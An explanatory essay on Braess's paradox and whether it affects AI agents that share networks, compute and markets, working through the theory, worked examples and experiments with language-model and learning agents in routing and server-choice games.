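# Does Braess's paradox apply to AI agents sharing compute, networks and markets?

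## How Braess's paradox works and what it requires

Braess's paradox is that opening an extra route in a congested network can make every user slower if each user takes the route that is quickest for itself. Dietrich Braess, a German mathematician, published it in 1968 with a small road network as his example. Researchers have since found the same effect in models of telecommunication networks, electrical circuits and queues.

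Whether Braess's paradox also holds for AI agents that share servers, networks or markets is a fairly old question. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied data networks with a software agent on every router. In a simulation from *Collective Intelligence and Braess' Paradox*, new capacity lowered a network's total throughput when every agent sent its traffic down the path that was best for that traffic. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had language models play a repeated routing game on Braess's network. A LessWrong post, *Does Braess's paradox show up in markets?*, reasoned that the paradox should appear wherever many agents choose among pathways and some choices impose costs on others that nobody pays for. More broadly, Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI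 agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that greater sophistication can help or harm a population of agents competing for a scarce resource, depending on the capacity per agent.

Unlike Johnson's result, which is about cleverer agents, Braess's paradox is about extra routes. Agents can crowd each other, waste capacity and coordinate badly even when nobody has changed the system. Braess's paradox is much narrower than that, as an example shows.

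### The standard example

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, use a simplified version of Braess's network. One unit of traffic must travel from a source to a destination by one of two routes. The users are nonatomic, meaning each is too small to noticeably affect congestion. The upper route starts with a link whose delay equals its load x and ends with a link whose delay is always 1. The lower route has the same two kinds of link in the opposite order. Half the traffic takes each route, so everyone's delay is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

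Now someone opens a cross link with zero delay from the midpoint of the upper route to the midpoint of the lower one. A user can take the congestible link at the start of the upper route, cross over, and finish on the congestible link at the end of the lower route, avoiding both fixed delays. The first user to do this has a total delay of 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, a third less than before.

Others follow, and each adds load to a congestible link that it was not using before. Suppose a share z of the traffic has switched, drawn equally from the two old routes. Each congestible link then carries (1 + z)/2, so the delay is 1 + z on the shortcut and 1.5 + z/2 on the old routes. Once half the traffic has switched, the delay on the shortcut is 1.5, the same as everyone had at the start, while the delay on the old routes is 1.75. Users therefore keep switching until all the traffic is on the shortcut and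 everyone has a delay of 2. A user who went back to an old route would gain nothing, because the full congestible link and the fixed link would each add a delay of 1.

This end point is an equilibrium, a state in which no user can do better by changing only its own choice. For nonatomic users, this means that all the routes in use have the same delay and no unused route is quicker, a condition transport researchers call Wardrop's principle. If delays vary continuously with load and never fall as load rises, an equilibrium always exists, and all equilibria have the same total delay. The equilibrium delay is therefore well defined both before and after a change.

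Braess's paradox doesn't depend on users being foolish or badly informed. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a version with no decision makers, which Cohen and Horowitz built out of strings and springs. When one taut string is cut, the weight hanging from the device rises. An AI agent that is better than a human driver at finding the quickest route isn't protected by that skill, because it just finds the shortcut sooner.

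The price of anarchy, the usual measure of how inefficient an equilibrium can be, is the total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. In the example with the cross link open, the equilibrium delay is 2 and the lowest possible delay is still 1.5, achieved by ignoring the link, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in any network whose delays are linear in load. This bound also limits the paradox. Users could always ignore an added link, so the lowest possible total delay afterwards can't exceed the equilibrium total before. With linear delays, an added link can therefore raise total delay by at most a third, as it does in the standard example.

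The paradox is worse when delays rise more steeply with traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that for general delay functions the price of anarchy has no upper bound. With x⁴ in place of x in the example, adding the link raises the delay from about 1.06 to 2, an increase of 88%. The US Bureau of Public Roads' formula for travel time contains a fourth power.

### Why the level of demand matters

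The cross link adds the most delay when demand is one unit of traffic. If demand is d, each route carries d/2 without the cross link, and the delay is 1 + d/2. With the link, all traffic takes the shortcut as long as d is at most 1, and the delay is 2d. When d is between 1 and 2, enough traffic returns to the old routes to keep the load on each congestible link at 1, so the delay stays at 2. When d is above 2, the congestible links are so slow that no traffic uses the cross link.

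| Demand d | Delay without the link | Delay with the link | Effect of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | helps |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | none |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | harms most |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | harms |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.50 | unused |

The link helps below d = 2/3, harms between 2/3 and 2, and makes no difference above that. Braess's original network behaves the same way. In *The Braess Paradox*, Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) calculate that when six vehicles enter per unit of time, each has a travel time of 83 without the added link and 92 with it. Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' paradox*, showed that harm in this network occurs only when demand is between 2.58 and 8.89. Anna Nagurney generalised the upper limit in *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases* (2010) by showing that in any network with the paradox, enough extra demand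 makes it disappear, because the new route goes unused.

These results describe traffic that has already settled, and moving traffic fits them less neatly. In *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic*, Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2022) simulated individual vehicles on a small grid of streets with stop signs, each vehicle taking the route with the lowest predicted travel time. The added path saved time when demand was low, but at high demand it lengthened the average trip by 10% to 16%, depending on the length of the streets. Use of the added path rose with demand and then fell, as the theory predicts, but the path still lengthened trips at the high end of the range they tested. A heavily loaded system may therefore still be subject to the paradox.

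So far the amount of traffic has been fixed, which is often unrealistic. With elastic demand, use falls when delay or price rises. Suppose demand is d = 2.5 − delay. Without the link, d = 2.5 − (1 + d/2), so demand is 1 and delay is 1.5, as in the fixed-traffic case. With the link, d = 2.5 − 2d, so demand is about 0.83 and delay is about 1.67. Delay rises by 11%, compared with 33% when traffic is fixed, because some users leave and the congestible links are less full.

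Elastic demand softens the paradox but doesn't remove it. The delay figure understates the harm because it omits the users who left, who lost whatever the trip was worth to them beyond its cost. With them included, the users' total net benefit (the area under the demand line and above the cost, here d²/2) falls from 0.50 to about 0.35, a drop of 31%.

Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, ran the same comparison on Braess's own network. The added link raised the cost from 70.14 to 80.00 and cut use from 3.66 to 3.33. Levinson then tried 143 different demand curves. The link raised the cost and cut use in 97 of them, and use rose in the other 46. The 97 isn't a probability, since it depends on which curves Levinson chose, but the direction of the change in use is a useful diagnostic. If use rises after an addition and the demand curve hasn't moved, the cost must have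 fallen, so any problem the system has isn't Braess's paradox.

### Which networks are immune

Some networks can't show the paradox at any level of demand, whatever their delays. Milchtaich (2006), in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, proved that a network with one origin and one destination is immune exactly when it is series-parallel, meaning that it can be built by only joining routes end to end or side by side, with no cross connection. Every other such network contains the five-link network from the standard example, and the paradox appears in it for some choice of delays.

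A network can be immune to Braess's paradox and still be used inefficiently. In Milchtaich's example, visitors to a seaside town with two beaches choose one beach on Saturday and one on Sunday. The near beach gets crowded quickly, while reaching the far one adds two units of inconvenience. At equilibrium everybody goes to the near beach on both days, and each visitor's inconvenience is 4. If they took turns, it would be 3.5. Because the network is series-parallel, no added route caused this inefficiency and closing one won't fix it. A high price of anarchy doesn't establish the paradox either, because it compares an equilibrium with an ideal plan, while Braess's paradox compares two equilibria. A network of two parallel links is enough to reach the worst price of anarchy for linear delays. Evidence that agents use a shared system wastefully is therefore not evidence of the paradox.

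The theorem holds only if all users care about the same costs in the same way, which matters for AI agents. When users differ, fewer networks are immune. Milchtaich showed that a network is then immune only if every route has at least one link that no other route uses. The beach town's network does not meet this requirement. If the town charges half the visitors a large toll for the near beach on Saturday and the other half the same toll on Sunday, the two halves end up taking turns, and everyone's cost drops from 4 to 3.5 without anyone paying the toll. Abolishing the tolls would then make everyone worse off, which is a paradox in a series-parallel network.

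In many shared systems, unlike road networks, users choose sets of resources rather than paths. *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues, 2017) gives the condition under which such systems avoid the paradox. A matroid is a family of "independent" sets in which every subset of an independent set is also independent, and a smaller independent set can always add some element of a larger one and remain independent. Its bases are the largest independent sets. If each group of users chooses among the bases of a matroid, improving resources or reducing demand can never leave anyone worse off at equilibrium. The routes in the standard example are not the bases of a matroid, because all bases have the same size and the route using the shortcut has three links while the old routes have two.

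In the simplest matroid, each user picks one server from a list. When everyone has the same list, a short proof shows that Braess's paradox can't occur. Suppose a new server opened and the equilibrium delay went up. Every server would then have at least the new, higher delay, so every server that was in use before would have to carry more load than before. This is impossible, because those servers were already carrying all the demand. The matroid theorem extends the conclusion to groups with different lists. So adding a machine to a pool can't cause Braess's paradox when each job needs one machine and goes wherever the delay is lowest. This conclusion doesn't extend to jobs that pass through several shared stages.

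Fujishige and colleagues required immunity to hold however the groups' resources overlap. *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox* (Chen, Wang and Yu, 2026) settles the case where the overlap is fixed, in which more systems are immune. Suppose one group of users needs either resources a and b together or resource c alone. By itself, this group is immune. Now add a group that must use a and another that must use b. Improving a can draw the flexible users towards a and b, which leaves the users who must use b worse off. The paper's definition of the paradox requires only that *some* group ends up worse off, which is a weaker condition than everyone being slower. Claims about real systems should make clear which is meant.

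### How common the paradox is

Most large networks are not series-parallel, so the theorems don't rule out the paradox in them. Valiant and Roughgarden showed that in a natural model of large random networks, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows, there is some traffic rate at which removing some set of links cuts the equilibrium delay by a constant factor. Chung, Young and Zhao, in *Braess's Paradox in Expanders*, extended this result to sparser and more uneven networks, which are closer to the internet or the power grid. Their proof also explains why the paradox occurs. A well-connected network has so many routes through the middle that crossing it adds almost no delay, so the middle acts like the zero-delay cross link. The significant delays are on the links next to the source and the destination.

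The theorems guarantee harm only at *some* traffic rate, which may not be the rate the network actually carries, and the links to remove are a carefully chosen set. They don't imply that the next upgrade will make delays worse. According to Nagurney and Nagurney's summary, an older result by Steinberg and Zangwill found that, under reasonable assumptions, the paradox is about as likely to occur as not, but the calculation assumes linear delays. Checking a given network for the paradox is also difficult. *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. In practice, someone has to measure what happened to delays after the upgrade.

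### A strict test

Four questions separate Braess's paradox from its many lookalikes.

1. **Did someone add an option or capacity?** Telling users about an option that already existed counts. *On Information Controls* (2026) reinterprets the free cross link as one that was there all along and that users have only just heard of, and the arithmetic doesn't change. A system that slowed down with no new option has some other problem.

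2. **Did the users choose for themselves, and did they settle?** The paradox can't occur when one controller routes all the traffic to minimise total delay, because the controller would leave a harmful link empty. (With a handful of large operators, it depends on how much of the traffic each one controls.) And if users are still lurching from one option to another, the lurching itself may be what causes the delay.

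3. **Were they worse off under the same demand conditions?** This means the same demand curve, since the number of users may change along it. Most of the famous road cases are weak here. New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990 and traffic improved; Seoul shut one of its three main tunnels in 1999 with a similar result. Nagurney and Nagurney list these as possible examples, but they add that it is hard to control demand or measure travel times on real roads, and that many of the accounts come from the popular press. Some of the drivers may simply have stayed at home.

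4. **Would removing the addition help?** Close the cross link in the standard example, let the traffic settle again, and the delay returns to 1.5. If users are just as slow after the removal, the addition wasn't what slowed them down.

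## How the number, design and learning of AI agents change the result

Braess's paradox can occur with finitely many users, although it is often said to need infinitely many. The textbook model uses nonatomic users, who each control a negligible share of the traffic, mainly because they make the mathematics easier. The effect depends on how much traffic each decision maker controls. A decision maker with a lot of traffic slows itself down when it crowds a link, so it has a reason to hold back, while a very small one has almost none.

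### From many users to a few operators

Suppose the traffic in the standard example, with the added link open, is divided equally among n operators, each of which minimises the total delay of its own fleet. (The results here are calculated from the example, not taken from a study.) Each operator has y of its traffic on a congestible link with total load X. If it puts a little more traffic there, each unit adds X + y to its fleet's total delay, where X is the delay of the added traffic and y comes from slowing the operator's other traffic on the link. The alternative is a fixed link with a delay of 1, so the operator adds traffic until X + y = 1. Since the n operators are identical, X = ny, which gives y = 1/(n + 1) and X = n/(n + 1).

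In each half of a trip, a share X of the traffic takes the congestible link, which has a delay of X, and the rest takes the fixed link, which has a delay of 1. The average delay for the whole trip is therefore 2(X² + 1 − X), which equals 2(n² + n + 1)/(n + 1)² for n operators. Without the added link, the average delay is 1.5 for any number of operators.

| Equal operators | Traffic using the added link | Average delay | Increase over 1.5 |
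|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.50 | none |
| 2 | 33% | 1.56 | 4% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.63 | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 1.83 | 22% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.98 | 32% |
| no limit | 100% | 2.00 | 33% |

Two operators are enough to produce a mild form of the paradox, and ten produce most of the damage. The formula doesn't include the number of agents, so a million agents run by two companies count as two decision makers, provided that each company plans for its whole fleet. A company that lets each agent look for its own fastest route counts as many decision makers, whatever its market share.

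Real operators are rarely the same size. Suppose one operator controls half the traffic and splits it evenly between the two old routes, avoiding the added link. The other users are nonatomic and choose freely, and they all take the added link. Each congestible link then carries 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the operator's agents have a delay of 1.75 and everyone else has a delay of 1.5.

Staying off the link is the operator's best choice, because its agents would have a delay of 2 if it sent them over the link too. But its rivals gain more from this than it does. Their delay falls by 0.5 per agent, while its own agents' delay falls by 0.25. The same is true at any size. An operator with a share T of the traffic gets a delay of 2 − T/2 by staying off the link, and everyone else gets 2 − T. A company that sells speed would therefore look slower than its competitors because it was holding back. If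 customers left as a result, T would shrink and everyone's delay would rise.

Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, proved that a similar pattern holds in networks of parallel links, where Braess's paradox can't occur. When some users form coalitions that each minimise their members' total delay, everyone is better off than with no coalitions. But large coalitions do worse than small ones, and users who join none do best.

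### Eighteen copies of GPT-4o

The routing game that Goodyear and colleagues gave to language models has just 18 agents, each controlling a single vehicle. Each congestible link costs 10 points per vehicle on it, and each fixed link costs 210. Without the added link, which they call the bridge, nine agents take each route at equilibrium, at a cost of 300 each. With the bridge, all 18 take it and the cost rises to 360 each, which is Braess's paradox. An agent that leaves the bridge swaps a link costing at most 180 for one costing 210, so its cost rises by at least 30 whatever the others do.

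The players were 18 separate sessions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each told to maximise its own payoff. They played 40 rounds with the bridge or 40 without it. The prompt's description of earlier rounds varied between runs in three ways. It contained either the full transcript, including the agent's own past reasoning, or a short summary. It gave either the agent's payoff or its regret, meaning how much higher its payoff would have been on its best route if everyone else's choices had stayed the same. It listed either everyone's routes or only the agent's own. The average number of agents on the bridge depended heavily on these differences.

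| History in the prompt | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, everyone's routes | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoff, own route only | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret, own route only | 17.52 | 17.71 |

When Amnon Rapoport and colleagues ran the same game with people, an average of 14.82 took the bridge. Goodyear and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms for comparison, and an average of about 13.8 agents took the bridge.

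The descriptions that brought play closest to equilibrium also made the group worse off, because the equilibrium in this game is a bad outcome. Regret is always zero on the bridge and at least 30 on any other route, so it makes the bridge easy to find after a few rounds. Payoffs are more confusing, because an agent on a full bridge earns only 40 points, which looks like a reason to switch even though any other route would earn less.

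If the number on each route had stayed at the average in the table, the cost per agent would be about 357 for agents shown summaries, regret and only their own routes, and about 298 for agents shown transcripts, payoffs and everyone's routes. For people it would be about 336. The true costs were higher, especially for agents with transcripts, because the number on each route varied from round to round, and a rise above the average adds more to the total cost than an equal fall below it saves.

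Goodyear and colleagues found mostly bad guesses about congestion in the agents' written reasoning, so the 4.74 shouldn't be read as cooperation. One agent avoided the bridge because its first link had been crowded, and another worried that everyone else would think of the bridge too. This evidence is thin (one agent in the last round of one run for each description), but agents with transcripts also played badly without the bridge. On average, only about 15% of them took the emptier of the two routes, compared with 50% in an even split. Such a lopsided split means an average cost of at least 344 per agent, compared with 300 at equilibrium. With summaries, about 40% took the emptier route, for an average cost of at least 304.

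The experiment shows the paradox clearly for agents with summaries and regret, whose costs rose from a little over 300 to nearly 360 when the bridge opened. For agents with transcripts and payoffs, much of the inefficiency existed before the bridge opened, and the bridge may not have raised their costs at all.

The 18 copies of one model didn't work out that they should all stay off the bridge, partly because the prompt didn't tell them that the other drivers were copies. But knowing this wouldn't have been enough. If all 18 make the same choice, the bridge is their best option, with a cost of 360 each, compared with 390 if they all take one of the old routes. To get below 360, the copies have to choose differently from each other. For example, each could toss a coin between the two old routes, which would give an average cost of about 305. But if the others were all tossing coins, any one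 agent could cut its expected cost to 190 by taking the bridge.

Sharing a model is therefore very different from sharing an operator, because an operator counts the delay of all its agents, while each copy of a model counts only its own. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar …* (2026) makes a related distinction between agents that randomise independently with the same probability, which is safe, and agents that apply the same deterministic reasoning to a shared history, which will move together.

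### Would newer models do better?

There doesn't seem to be a published rerun of the bridge game on models from 2025 or 2026, and Goodyear and colleagues left reasoning models to future work. The closest later experiment is *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). It used two identical parallel roads, so Braess's paradox was impossible, but it shows how copies of newer models behave when they share a congested system.

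Fifty copies of GPT-5.4-mini chose between the two roads every round. An even split gave everyone a trip of 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average was 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the message and switch to that road. The average rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents took the other road. A typical agent there could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, so this was a shared mistake rather than an equilibrium. Groups of 20 people who got the same warning averaged 62 minutes, apparently because some habitually followed the message and others avoided the road it named.

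More reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini, lowering its average to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, averaged about 92 minutes at its default reasoning setting, even without the warning. Newer models and more reasoning therefore don't guarantee good results here.

This result may not carry over to the bridge game. In the two-road game, the best choice depends on what everyone else will do, and copies of one model tend to make the same wrong prediction. Agents in the bridge game don't need to predict anything, because taking the bridge is best whatever the others do. I suspect that a model that reasons better will find the bridge more reliably, whatever its prompt looks like, and end up closer to 360, which is worse for the group.

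 That remains a prediction until someone runs the game.

### Learning agents that never settle

Simpler agents sometimes do better than the equilibrium because they keep learning. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) reports simulations of 100 agents on the standard example with the link open, for 100,000 rounds. In Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error method, each agent keeps an estimate of the delay on each route. It usually takes the route with the lowest estimate, but 1% of the time it picks a route at random. After each trip, it updates its estimate for the route it used, moving it part of the way towards the delay it just experienced. The learning rate sets how far the estimate moves.

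These agents didn't stay at the equilibrium delay of 2. Average delay would drop suddenly towards 1.5, rise slowly as agents returned to the shortcut, and then drop again. This happens because an agent updates only its estimate for the route it has taken. Its estimates for the other routes can be out of date, and many agents whose old estimates favour those routes may leave the shortcut together. When the researchers let agents also learn about the routes they had *not* taken, the cycles weakened and delays rose towards the equilibrium. Regret had much the same effect on GPT-4o, since regret also carries information about routes not taken.

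The cycles reduce the harm from the added link but can't turn it into a benefit, because 1.5 is the lowest average delay possible with the link open. The cycles also depend on all agents using suitable settings. The best shared learning rate was about 0.6. If a different designer controls each agent, a designer who expects the others to use 0.6 does better with about 0.01, which averages out the fluctuations that the fast learners create. If everyone uses a very low rate, a lone designer gains by choosing a high one. No learning rate is stable when all designers use it, and the same is true of the rate of random exploration. Designers also gain by using information about other agents' results whenever they can get it, although the group does worse when everyone has it.

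Carissimo and colleagues conclude that competing designers would end up with a mixture of settings and little or no improvement on the equilibrium. Their simulations, which changed one agent at a time in an otherwise fixed population, show that the good settings are unstable. The evidence for the final outcome is weaker, because they didn't simulate the designers' competition to its end.

Learning speed also affects who gains while a network is adjusting. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) models a version of Braess's network with two starting points and 100 agents at each. The added link raises the total equilibrium cost from 300 to 400, or from 1.5 to 2 per agent. In the simulations, groups that learned faster got more of the benefit of new routes before the others adapted. An agent's early success with a new link is therefore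 poor evidence that the link is good for everyone, or that it will stay good for that agent.

### One designer for all the agents

A single designer can avoid the contest by changing the agents' goals. Wolpert and Tumer did this for data networks more than twenty years ago, using a method they called collective intelligence. They scored each router's agent on the total cost of all traffic minus what that total would be without the agent's contribution. The subtracted part doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so the agent can improve its score only by lowering the total cost. Scoring every agent on the total cost alone would align their goals equally well, but in a large network each agent would struggle to detect its own effect among everyone else's.

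The standard example shows why this works. On a link whose delay equals its load x, an extra user adds 2x to total delay, x from its own trip and x from slowing the others. When traffic is split evenly between the old routes, each congestible link has a load of 0.5, so using it adds 1 to the total, the same as using a fixed link. The shortcut then adds as much total delay as either old route, so the agents have no reason to leave the best arrangement.

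In Wolpert and Tumer's simulation of Braess's network with four units of load, adding the link raised the average cost from 72.00 to 87.37 when agents used the shortest path. With the new goals, the average cost rose from 72.25 to 73.41. With three units of load, the link raised the shortest-path cost from 66.50 to 73.00 but lowered the cost under the new goals from 66.65 to 64.45. In these runs, though, a version of the algorithm with full knowledge of the network's loads made about half the decisions. Without that help, the simple learners did worse than shortest-path routing on the largest network.

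The method also requires that nobody can change an agent's goal back. In the standard example, if everyone else were split evenly between the old routes, a user who minimised its own delay again would have a delay of 1 instead of 1.5. One company can prevent this inside its own network, but separate companies would need some way to hold each other to the agreed goals.

### What communication can and can't do

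If the agents could talk, they could easily agree to split nine and nine in the bridge game and pay 300 each. But any one agent that broke the agreement and took the bridge would pay only 190. Because the bridge is each agent's best choice whatever the others do, neither learning the others' plans nor believing their promises gives it a reason to stay off. Communication is much more useful when the bridge is closed, because the agents then only have to settle who takes which route, and nobody gains by switching once they have split evenly.

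Promises can work if the game continues and agents can punish cheating. Suppose that all 18 agents stay off the bridge until somebody uses it, and then all use it from then on. A cheater saves 110 points once and loses 60 in every later round. By direct calculation, cheating leaves an agent worse off on average if the chance of another round is always at least 65%. The arrangement fails in a game with a known last round, such as the 40-round experiment. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The arrangement also requires agents to notice a single cheat, and one faulty agent could end the cooperation for everyone.

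An outside adviser faces a similar limit, because private recommendations to nonatomic users who respond optimally can't improve on the ordinary equilibrium. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, avoided this limit by using agents that were still learning. Their recommender sent signals to between 100 and 900 Q-learners, each of which kept separate delay estimates for each signal. The signal an agent received determined which estimates it acted on and updated. By choosing these signals, the recommender could bring the group close to the best possible average delay, and it did better with more signals available. Signals that never changed had no effect, and random signals gave worse results than sending no signals.

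The recommender's method is closer to manipulation than to advice, because it works by keeping agents convinced that the shortcut is slower than it really is. To do this, it needs access to every agent's internal estimates. The researchers suspect it would fail on learners that reliably converge on their best option. For those agents, someone has to change the costs, bind the agents to an agreement or close the link.

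## Where shared compute and networks meet the conditions

Braess's paradox can affect AI agents when their tasks pass through two or more shared services in a row. The following invented example has the same structure as the standard network.

Suppose many agents have tasks with two steps, such as searching a set of documents and summarising the results. Each step can run on a service that all the agents share or on a private one. A private service always takes 10 seconds. A shared service takes 10 seconds multiplied by the fraction of tasks that use it, so it takes 5 seconds when half of them do. The two shared services use incompatible file formats, so no task can use both. At equilibrium, half the tasks use the shared search, half use the shared summariser, and every task takes 15 seconds.

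Then a developer releases a free connector that converts one format into the other instantly. The first task to use both shared services takes only 10 seconds, so other agents adopt the connector too. Once they all have, each shared service takes 10 seconds and every task takes 20. An agent that went back to a private service would gain nothing. The shared services play the part of the congestible links, the private ones are the fixed links, and the connector is the added link. (Agents could also run both steps privately, which the standard network doesn't allow, but that takes 20 seconds and so never beats the alternatives.)

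Speeding up the connector can slow everyone down. If the connector takes c seconds and c is less than 5, everyone's equilibrium time is 20 − c seconds. Cutting the connector's time from 3 seconds to 1 therefore raises everyone's time from 17 seconds to 19. A connector that takes 5 seconds or more does no harm, because nobody gains by using it.

The example depends on both shared services slowing down noticeably under load. If their providers add machines as demand grows, so that each service always takes 5 seconds, the connector cuts the time from 15 seconds to 10. As in the standard network, the connector also does harm only when demand is moderate.

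### Queues and load balancing

The delay at a real server usually rises slowly with load at first and then very steeply as the server approaches its capacity, rather than in proportion to load. Cohen and Kelly (1990), in *A paradox of congestion in a queuing network*, showed that the paradox can still occur with delays like this. Their network has the standard shape, with queues in place of the congestible links.

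In Kameda's *Models of Paradoxical Coincident Cost Degradation in Noncooperative Networks*, the average time at a queue is 1/(φ − load), where φ is the queue's service rate. Each fixed link takes 2 units of time and the added link takes 1. Suppose φ and total traffic are both 3. Without the added link, each queue has a load of 1.5 and the trip takes 2.67 units. With the added link, each queue has a load of 2 and the trip takes 3 units, which is 12.5% longer.

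In this network the increase is always below 50%, but it can be greater in larger networks. Kameda describes one with eight nodes in which three added links raise everyone's delay from 1 to 4. That example is a worst case rather than a typical one, because it uses links whose delay jumps from 0 to 1 once their load passes a threshold. Long chains of shared services could still be more exposed to such increases than the two-step task above.

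Load balancing can produce a different version of the paradox. In *Braess-like paradoxes in distributed computer systems*, Kameda, Altman and colleagues (2000) found that added capacity could slow every user down, but only when the number of decision makers was finite.

Kameda's simplest case has two identical servers, each with its own dispatcher. Suppose each server can complete 1.5 jobs a second and receives 1, so that a job takes 2 seconds on average. A new link lets each dispatcher send jobs to the other server, but each transfer adds 2 seconds to that job's time. Each dispatcher minimises the average time of its own jobs, so it sends some to the other server, even though that server is just as busy, because this shortens the queue for the rest. At equilibrium, each sends a quarter of its jobs to the other. The two flows cancel out, so both servers are as busy as before, but the transfers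 raise the average time to 2.5 seconds.

A single operator of both servers would never transfer a job. Jobs would not be transferred either if each were routed separately to minimize its own time, since a transfer takes 2 seconds and the queue at the other server is no shorter. So having only a few large operators causes the paradox here, although it makes the paradox less severe in the standard example. The possible harm grows as the servers get busier. Kameda's formula implies that the link can at worst roughly double the average time when the servers are 90% busy, and more than triple it at 95%. However, Kameda wrote in 2013 that nobody seemed to have reported serious damage of this kind from a real shared system.

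Legrand and Touati (2007), in *Non-Cooperative Scheduling of Multiple Bag-of-Task Applications*, studied a system in which the paradox can't occur. One machine sends tasks for several applications to a set of workers. Each application has its own scheduler, which tries to complete as many of that application's tasks as possible, and each worker divides its bandwidth and processing power fairly. They proved that adding a worker, bandwidth or processing power never makes every application slower.

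The equilibrium can still be wasteful. In one example, two applications are each suited to a different worker. Each completes 1 task per unit of time if they keep to their own workers, but only 0.75 if both use both workers. In another example, four applications share one worker, and extra bandwidth lowers the highest, lowest and average throughput, although Legrand and Touati's formulas imply that two of the four applications gain.

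These results differ because of what the routes share. Each of Legrand and Touati's workers has its own link, so a task sent to one worker doesn't slow tasks sent to another. In the standard network, the shortcut adds load to both links that the old routes depend on, and in Kameda's example the transfers take time without reducing the load on either server. Legrand and Touati also tried a version in which the central machine can send to only one worker at a time, so all tasks compete for one outgoing connection. Their preliminary simulations suggested that the paradox may occur in this version.

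### Choosing among parallel servers

Agents that share computing power often face a simpler choice between servers that could each handle a request. These servers act as parallel routes, so adding one can't increase everyone's delay at equilibrium.

That guarantee is about delay, but overloaded services often reject requests instead of delaying them. Ziedins (2007), in *A Paradox in a Queueing Network with State-Dependent Routing and Loss*, gives examples in which arrivals choose between parallel two-stage queues of limited length, each trying to avoid being turned away. Speeding up the second stage can change their choices in a way that increases total losses. Liu, Wang and Zheng (2023), in *Distributed Decisions on Optimal Load Balancing in Loss Networks*, also cite work by Bean and colleagues that found a Braess-like paradox in networks that drop traffic. The guarantee is therefore weaker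 for services that reject requests, at least when a job must pass through more than one stage.

Agents can use parallel servers badly even where Braess's paradox is impossible. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with 16 language-model agents, each with one job to finish before a deadline. In every round, an agent chose server A, chose server B or waited. Server A was down for two rounds, then recovered and could take six jobs a round. Server B could take two a round throughout. The agents' status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as down after A had recovered.

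In the main test, nine agents had one round left, and all saw a record of a job that server A, the larger of two, had just completed. Together, the servers could complete eight of the nine jobs. Four of the five models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent 68% of its requests to the smaller server and completed an average of 4.9.

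This concentration on A was not an equilibrium, because when all nine agents choose A, each has a 67% chance of success, and any one of them could raise its chance to 100% by switching to B. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that at equilibrium, agents who know the capacities and the number of competitors would each choose A with a probability of 0.81, and the group would complete 7.3 jobs on average. The extra capacity didn't cause the loss either. The group could complete at most two jobs a round while A was down, so A's recovery helped, though less than it could have.

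The agents crowded onto server A because their identical prompts gave each of them the same, very high probability of choosing it. Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each agent got a different one.

| Jobs completed, out of 8 | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
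|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol and Gemini chose A about equally often whether the agents in a group shared a number or had different ones, but they did better with different numbers because the agents no longer all made the same choice. Haiku ignored the numbers, even when told that nine agents were competing. It did follow an explicit rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A, which raised its average to 7.46. None of this matters when there is capacity to spare. Sending everything to A did no harm when six jobs were left instead of nine, or when there was a second round to go.

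In the two-road study by Ezaki and colleagues, crowding also came from too many drivers choosing the same road, and differences between the drivers helped too. The average trip took 65 minutes when 5 of 20 agents got a warning that others might switch roads and the rest got the previous day's travel times. It took 71 minutes when no agents got the warning and 95 when all of them did. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

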